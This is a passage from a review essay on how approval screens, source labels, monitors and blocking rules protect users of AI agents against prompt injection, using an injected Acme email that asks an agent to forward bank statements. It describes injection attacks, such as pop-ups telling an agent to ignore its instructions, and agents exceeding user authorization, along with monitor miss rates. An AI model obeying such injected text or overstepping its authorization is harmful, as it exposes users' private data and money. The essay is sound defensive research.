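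The paper is inconsistent about how many people were in each group. Its text reports that random assignment gave groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. Only the sizes in the tables produce the paper's overall rate of 14.1%:

(183 × 8.6% + 60 × 20.0% + 60 × 25.0%) ÷ 303 = 14.1%

The group sizes in the text would give 17.8%. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups as uneven as 183, 60 and 60. The researchers may have recruited the groups at different times or filled them by some other rule, so differences between the people could explain part of the result. The text also describes the choice of tasks as random, but an appendix says the medical and coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds.

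The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks, although the paper presents them as shares of people. The 8.6% figure matches 47 of the 549 tasks, but would be 15.7 of the 183 people who did them. Another table lists 85 people, or 28% of the sample, as having perceived an attack, which presumably includes anyone who noticed one in at least one of their three tasks.

The paper also has smaller errors. One passage presents 2.7% and 17.2% as rates of perception, but they are rates of correct description. The text gives a p-value of 0.045 for the link between self-reported vigilance and noticing an attack, but the table gives 0.054, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

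The alert probably did help compared with the notice, since the gap between them is large, but the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often a warning makes people suspicious of sound work, and someone who answered "unsure" every time would have a perfect score for perceiving risk. The correct descriptions are better evidence because people couldn't produce them by being vaguely suspicious.

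The alert's apparent effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Perceived a risk, with the notice | Perceived a risk, with the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Managing email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

The alert group had 60 people and each task went to about a third of them, so the 15% for email would be three people out of 20. Li and colleagues think the alert helped most where checking was easy. A reader can spot an odd spelling in a cover letter, but finding out what an agent did across a mailbox takes work, especially after it has deleted the messages. If they are right, a line naming the email that prompted an action should help by making the check easier, though the study didn't test this.

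People who missed the attack often reported more trust in AI systems afterwards, particularly if they had seen reminders or alerts. One of them said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant than people who noticed it (4.59 out of 5, versus 3.96). The study had no unwarned group, so it can't show how much of the added trust came from the warnings and how much came from an agent that appeared to do its job. But the comments suggest that some people took a warning as a sign that somebody else was watching for trouble. People could misread a source label in the same way.

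### Evidence beside an AI's answers

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that gives people specific evidence to check, which a general warning to be careful does not. The system splits a language model's answer into separate claims and links each one to evidence in the source papers. It also marks claims that lack support and any points in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two model-written drafts, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations.

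Their trust in the model, on a seven-point scale, was 4.22 with citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015). Their editing hardly changed. The preregistered measure was

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version)

so a draft that nobody touched scores 1. The average was 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be chance. With citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

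This measure counts edits regardless of what they fix, so someone who corrected the one false number in a draft would still score close to 1. Participants also had only about 20 minutes per task and a slow system, and one wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more, though users of mail agents are often in a hurry too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 participants for reasons such as rushing, nonsense answers or delays that kept them from using the display. The result is still a good reason not to treat lower trust as evidence of better decisions.

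A much simpler display had a large effect in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Eighty-one people each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual each one was from 0 to 10. Some texts were accurate and others were fluent but made up. Each person saw one text without a label, one with a banner marking it as AI-generated, and one with a sidebar showing how many of its claims had supporting evidence, for example "5/5".

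| Label | Invented text | Accurate text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "AI-generated" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Sidebar with verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The researchers set the sidebar to be always right, showing full support for accurate texts and none for invented ones, so people could do well by copying it. The experiment shows that people will use a short label when they believe it, but it didn't test whether they would notice a wrong one. Wrong labels are likely, because in a test on 200 answers, the software meant to calculate the score ranked an accurate answer above a false one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

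The choice of topics may also have affected the ratings. The only invented text shown with the sidebar was about matcha, and the only accurate text shown without a label was about quantum computing. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with every combination of topic, label and accuracy.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Only the chatbot's label varied. A label stating only that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference to how they saw the chatbot. The strongest warning, which also described the effects of such flattery, slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's answers (by 0.14 standard deviations). The labels had little effect on how far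 people accepted the chatbot's advice.

Those labels described the whole chatbot and stayed the same whatever it wrote, so they couldn't help anyone tell good advice from bad. A source line on an approval screen would change from one request to the next. In that respect it is more like the sidebar, and people may pay it more attention.

### Following an agent's steps

People can also get evidence by following an agent's work as it happens. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each important step, shows the formula and the cells it affects, and lets the user correct just that step (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 2026). Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and a similar task with an agent that made all its changes at once.

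People felt more in control with PISTA and gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, but they completed about the same share of the work (53% with PISTA, 50% without). The number of problems found per session was 2.12 with PISTA and 1.75 without it. Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference, and the count includes problems that PISTA itself flagged. They also give two different averages for the number of prompts people sent with PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19. One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore felt less need to check its work thoroughly. Nothing in the results suggests that the agent had become more accurate, which would have made less checking reasonable.

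*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem more clearly. It reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people supervised the agent using its ordinary list of steps, summaries and screenshots. When asked to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes, they ended with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three added items, but the basket contained only two.

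The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. An injected step can also look reasonable, for example if the Acme email described the bank statements as part of the payment process.

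For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change in a group of 12. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Studies this small can't measure these effects precisely, but they are good reason for designers to measure accuracy as well as speed and confidence.

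People can also check a lot without learning what they need to know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

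### An experiment on the source line alone

None of these experiments varied a source label, such as "you asked for this" or "this came from the email", while keeping everything else the same. The Ledger study changed the amount and arrangement of the evidence, and Li and colleagues changed how forcefully a warning interrupted people. PaperTrail and the sidebar showed what supported a statement, not who asked for an action. These results therefore don't show whether source labels alone change decisions, though a direct test may have been published elsewhere.

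A direct test could ask people to supervise a mail agent while they do another job, such as sorting documents. They would earn a little for each harmless action that went through and lose more for each harmful one. Every approval screen would quote the user's instruction and give the exact action, recipient and attachments. The screens would differ in a single line, and the researchers would assign each person to one version at random:

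| Version | Line when the user asked | Line when an email asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filler | "Request received at 10:42" | "Request received at 10:42" |
| Warning | "Request received at 10:42" | "Check this request carefully" |
| Source | "Who asked: you" | "Who asked: an email from billing@acme.example, not you" |

The filler keeps the screens about the same length. The warning version is there because "not you" may work simply by sounding like a warning. If people refused just as many harmful requests after reading "Check this request carefully", naming the source would have added nothing.

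The label also must not give away the right answer, as the sidebar did. Each person would therefore see 40 requests in which the source and the harm don't always match:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asked | 28 requests, such as paying an invoice into the usual account | 4 requests, such as paying an invoice whose account number somebody has altered |
| An email asked | 4 requests, such as delaying a payment because a colleague has noticed a double bill | 4 requests, such as forwarding bank statements to a stranger |

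The main measure would be the unsafe approval rate for the four harmful requests that came from emails. The altered invoices would test for false reassurance, because "Who asked: you" is true of them and might lead people to overlook the new account number. The colleague's requests would show whether people start refusing everything that an email asked for. The researchers would also time each decision and compare early requests with late ones to measure habituation. At the end, they would ask participants who had requested the last action, to check whether they had read the line.

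For the sample size, suppose that people approve 33% of the harmful emailed requests with the filler and 25% with the source line. Those are close to the rates for the log and the Ledger. The number of independent decisions needed for each version is

n = k × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and k depends on how much risk of error the researchers accept. Two comparisons matter here, the source line against the filler and the source line against the warning. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in each, and a 5% risk of a false alarm split between them, k = (2.24 + 0.84)², or about 9.5. This gives

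n = 9.5 × (0.221 + 0.188) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 607

Each person makes four of these decisions, and somebody who is careless once will probably be careless again. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the number of decisions needed per version rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 971. That means 243 people per version, compared with 20 per screen in the Ledger study, and 729 in all, or 810 recruits if one in ten drops out. The correlation is a guess, and at 0.4 the experiment would need 1,002 people before dropouts.

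The difference between the source line and the warning is probably smaller than 8 points, so an experiment of this size might miss it. Detecting a 4-point difference would take roughly four times as many people. The experiment would measure the effect on ordinary work more precisely. With 28 harmless user requests per person and the same assumed correlation, it could estimate the change in the approval rate for those requests to within about 3 points.

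A null result would show only that the line adds little to a screen that already quotes the user's request and gives the full details. The line might still help on the screens with much less information that many products use. A positive result would apply only to labels that are always correct. A follow-up could mislabel a fifth of the requests, which is close to PACT's error rate on real tools, and measure how many harmful requests people approve because they are wrongly labeled as the user's own.

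## When should software ask the user, and when should it decide by source alone?

A source label helps only users who read it, and users read prompts less carefully the more often they see them. This habituation is the main reason to let software decide some cases by itself. Software can use the label without showing it to anyone, for example by refusing an action when the only instruction to take it came from an email.

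### How repetition affects attention

In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people answered the same dialog many times before a text field in it changed. Their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), added a comparison group who had seen the dialog only a few times. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about three times as high after few repetitions as after many.

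In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling, though it fell less for warnings that changed their appearance each time. The scans measured how people looked at warnings, not what they decided, but they suggest that somebody who misses a changed line may hardly have seen it. A source line is vulnerable to this problem because it changes only a few words on a screen that otherwise stays the same. Varying the screen's appearance might help, but would make imitations harder to recognise.

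Warnings can still work despite habituation. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million real browser warnings. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, but a third of Firefox's. Firefox could remember an exception, so its users may have seen the same warning less often, but the two designs also differed in other ways.

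The largest experiment on AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent used in it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

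That drop looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for each tester, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. In the bank study by Schechter and colleagues, people playing a role were less careful than customers using their own accounts, so real users may well catch more than 13.6%, though even twice that rate would be poor.

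### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. Anthropic treats these rates as a sign of fatigue, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in 500 is harmful, a user who judges every request perfectly will approve 99.8% of them, and a user who never reads them will approve 100%.

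Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so people do push back on some things. But the two rates don't measure the same kind of care, because a user may reject a plan to get a better one, which has little to do with safety.

Users' attempts to avoid the requests are better evidence of fatigue. In the same figures, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. To measure carelessness, a company needs the unsafe approval rate, which it can calculate only from harmful requests that somebody has identified or planted.

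### When most flags are false

Suppose a product flags actions that seem to come from outside data. The following numbers are hypothetical. One action in 500 is induced, and the label flags 95% of induced actions and 10% of legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 20 are induced and 19 of those get a flag, as do 998 of the 9,980 legitimate actions. The share of flags that are real is

19 ÷ (19 + 998) ≈ 1.9%

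or about one in 54. A user who approves every flagged action without reading it will be right 98% of the time, and will have learned from experience that the flag means very little.

The table shows the effect of lowering only the false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate actions that get flagged). The last column is based on an assumed 33 seconds per request, the median time people spent on the Ledger screen.

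| False-alarm rate | False flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real | Time to read them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 998 | 19 | 1.9% | over 9 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 19 | 16% | about 65 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 19 | 66% | about 16 minutes |

Catching the last 5% of induced actions would add one real flag, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would remove about 900 false ones. Cutting false alarms probably does more for safety if it keeps the user reading. If users refuse only 5% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, they will stop about one of the 19 flagged attacks.

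False-alarm rates in real systems span this whole range. Weng's prototype marked 87.0% of ordinary commands uninspectable, though its test collection weighted obscure tools heavily. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to review actions in place of the user. A fast filter checks each action, and a second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. With both stages, the rates were 0.4% and 17%.

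If these rates held in the hypothetical example, the filter alone would produce 848 false flags and about 19 real ones. The full system would produce 40 false flags and about 17 real ones, so 29% of its flags would be real, compared with 2% for the filter alone. Removing about 800 false flags seems worth losing about two real ones. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

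A false alarm also disrupts the user less if they don't have to read it. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The user hears about it only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Hiding or locking parts of a page

Before the agent proposes anything, software can also use the source to control what the agent reads and what it can click. FIDES and CaMeL do this for agents with structured tools, but a browser agent may issue only a command such as `click(101)`. On a shop's page, that click could buy a product, answer a review or open an advertisement.

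Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, describe a system that works out what each part of a page is for without first reading the parts that strangers wrote. A web page is a tree of nested elements. A "Reply" button may lie inside a review, which lies inside a section headed "Reviews". Prismata uses the path from the top of the tree to each element in several steps:

1. A language model receives only the user's task and decides which kinds of content it needs. The kinds are the site developer's own content, users' posts, sellers' listings and outside material such as advertisements.
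2. For each button, link or form field, a model sees the task and the path to that element, and decides whether the task needs it. An injected instruction elsewhere on the page isn't in this input, so it can't affect the decision.
3. A model labels the page from the top down, and the software locks each label before revealing the next level. A heading such as "Reviews" usually marks everything below it as users' content before the model has read any of it. A lower level can never get a more trusted label than the one above it.
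4. Ordinary code removes the content that the task doesn't need and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only. If the second and third steps disagree about an element, the stricter decision applies. The code also rejects any click on an element the agent may not use.

The third step, a form of label propagation, fails if an attacker's text lies on the path to a button with no heading or similar clue above it. Villa and colleagues found this in 94 of 90,408 cases of untrusted content (0.10%) in a sample of 5,664 pages, and 79 of the 94 were ordinary links. These counts are estimates because language models did the labeling.

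Researchers tested Prismata with GPT-5.4 mini on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed that the task was already complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
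| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The agent completed more tasks under attack because it no longer saw the pop-ups. No user had to approve anything, but the agent completed about three fewer ordinary tasks in every 100. With caching, the models cost 47% more to run.

Pop-ups are an easy case because hardly any task needs one. The researchers also ran WASP, a benchmark whose attacks use the site's own features, but only one of 42 end-to-end attempts succeeded without Prismata, so the test could show little about how well Prismata works. They say Prismata doesn't address attacks that stay within what the task allows, such as a fake review that misleads an agent choosing a product.

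On a webmail page, Prismata would have to leave Acme's email readable because the payment depends on it, so the agent would read the order to forward the bank statements. But the second step would probably disable the button for writing a new email, because paying an invoice doesn't require one. If the user had typed "do what Acme's email says", that step couldn't determine which buttons the email's instructions needed. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need all kinds of content and all the agent's powers, and leave those tasks to future work.

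### Using the Ledger's monitor as a gate

The monitor behind the Ledger screen can block actions itself. To test this, Hossain and colleagues gave two small language models tasks containing injected instructions and ran each task with and without this gate. Llama 3.1 8B carried out unauthorized actions in 52 of 120 runs without the gate (43.3%) and in six with it (5.0%). For Qwen3 8B, the number fell from 58 to seven. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the gate.

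In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations and raised false alerts on five of 120 legitimate actions, or 4.2%. At those rates, if only one action in 500 were a violation, the gate would block about 23 legitimate actions for every violation it stopped. The ratio would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers matched the legitimate cases to the attacks, which made them harder to judge than most ordinary actions.

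The monitor needs full records and a rule to check them against. When part of the record was missing, it detected 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%, because the gate also blocks whatever the monitor can't classify. Without the user's restriction to check against, the monitor detected only 37.5% of those violations, and false alerts rose to 12.5%. The user in the Acme case gave no such restriction.

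Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking what the monitor can decide and sending unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. That seems a good use of the user's attention, although the researchers haven't tested whether people decide these cases well.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could instead decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared this with two other designs, using the scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's goals. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a reviewing model referred to them. The third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting,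 and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests shown per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the user's goals that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Such actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

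The user-written rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. All the actions that read private information were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for those actions.

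After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The difference from the group with the reviewing model was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 16 of the 35 participants with rules came from the original random assignment. Yan recruited the rest later for that group alone, which weakens the comparison. The study also can't show why people with rules approved more of what they saw. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

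Reducing false alarms may help less than expected. In the group with the reviewing model, seven of the ten actions that the model referred to users were unrequested, a far higher share than one in 54, yet people approved nearly half of those seven. Some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance or the call to the airport. The agent, not an attacker, initiated the extra actions, so approving one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The requests described each action in plain language, and it remains untested whether people would have refused more of them if the screen had also stated "the agent chose this, not you".

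### Predicting what the user would decide

If people won't write firm rules, software could learn rules from their earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people recruited online to train an imaginary assistant. For each request for a piece of data, participants chose to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier choices and those of similar people.

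The model was right 85.1% of the time. When it predicted only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user would have to decide the rest. These figures cover only "always" and "never" choices, so they leave out cases where people wanted to be asked again. In that data, a program that always shared would be right 69% of the time. With no history of a person's choices, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. It also granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the person had chosen "never".

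Even a perfect prediction of the user's choices would repeat the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. An assistant that learned from Anthropic's 97% approval rate might learn to approve everything.

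The model's inputs include the user's query, the type of data and the tool requesting it, but not who wrote the instruction. If a user always lets the agent send bank statements to an accountant, the model could therefore learn that sharing statements is acceptable. To treat the Acme forwarding differently, it would also need the source of the instruction and the recipient as inputs.

### What rules and people each get wrong

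A rule works the same way on the thousandth action as on the first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers would have blocked in that experiment. It also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less.

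Anthropic has acted on these results. According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a research preview in March and became the default for most individual and team plans in August. In an October update, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Rules have more trouble with delegated instructions. With "do everything on my to-do list", a rule either blocks every item or accepts them all, including the stranger's line. Like Agent-Sentry's judge, the auto mode classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text that tools return. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations. It therefore can't read the to-do list or check where an account number came from. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance to make the classifier more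 resistant to injection.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would know at once whether they meant that, while a rule lacks this information. But whether users apply what they know depends on how many requests they have already seen.

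A rough calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that an action is unwanted, *H* the harm if an unwanted action runs, and *B* the benefit lost if a wanted one doesn't. If the software asks, the interruption costs *c*, and the user refuses a share *d* of unwanted actions and a share *r* of wanted ones. The expected costs are:

- allow: *q* × *H*
- block: (1 − *q*) × *B*
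- ask: *c* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *B*

This calculation uses invented values of $500 for *H*, $10 for *B* and 10 cents for *c*. It sets *q* at 2%, roughly its value for a flagged action in the hypothetical example. Allowing then costs $10.00 on average, and blocking costs $9.80. If users refuse 76% of unwanted actions and 14% of wanted ones, as they did with the Ledger, asking costs about $3.90 and is clearly the best choice. If they refuse only 5% and 3%, asking costs about $9.90, which is slightly better than allowing and slightly worse than blocking.

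If the label improves until 29% of flagged actions are unwanted, blocking costs $7.10, while asking costs about $36 even with attentive users. Blocking is cheaper because users still occasionally approve an unwanted action, and each such mistake is so expensive. If only one action in 10,000 is unwanted, allowing costs 5 cents, which is less than the cost of the interruption alone. Questions are therefore most useful when the software is unsure and the user is likely to know the answer. Asking in all other cases as well will lower *d* for the questions that matter.

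### Question, label, block or log entry

These drawbacks depend on who asked for the action and how much harm it could do. Weighing them in the Acme case and its variations suggests the following division, a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

| Who asked, and what could go wrong | Example | What the software should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, or a step the request needs; easy to undo | searching the inbox | log entry |
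| The user; details from outside that match earlier records | paying the invoice into last month's account | passive label, with time to cancel |
| The user; an important detail from outside that is new | paying the invoice into a new account | question about that detail |
| A source the user told the agent to follow; little at stake | adding a meeting from the to-do list | passive label |
| A source the user told the agent to follow; money, private data or deletion | sending bank statements because the to-do list says so | question that names who wrote the line, if known |
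| Only an outside source; private data leaves, or the action can't be undone | forwarding the statements because Acme's email says so | block, with a notice |
| Only an outside source; the message may matter to the user | a colleague's "hold off on Acme" | pause and ask |
| The agent; easy to undo | sorting invoices into a new folder | log entry |
| The agent; a lasting commitment | setting up a monthly payment | block, and let the agent suggest it |
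| Unknown | a line in a shared list with no recorded author | question if the stakes are high, otherwise a label |

A passive label is a short note beside the finished or pending action, such as "Paid $1,200 to account ending 4417, from Acme's email". It doesn't interrupt the user, so many people won't read it. It is suitable only where a mistake would do little harm or where the software has already checked the important details. If the bank already asks the user to approve each payment, the agent's software shouldn't ask again, but it should make sure a new account number is easy to see in the bank's approval request.

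Users should be able to override a block, but it should take more than one click. If the software blocks an emailed instruction to forward bank statements, the notice could read "An email contained a request for your bank statements. Nothing was sent." A user who does want to send them can type that request, naming the recipient and the files. The software can then treat the instruction as the user's own. Microsoft did something similar when it removed the button for running macros in downloaded documents. Acme's email could still persuade a user to type the request, but naming the outside address and the bank statements takes more thought than pressing "Allow".

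The colleague's message shows why software shouldn't block every instruction from outside. Following it causes only a short delay, although an attacker could send a similar message to hold up a payment. The agent should therefore pause and show the user the message and its verified sender, because the user can check whether Acme has billed twice and the software may not be able to.
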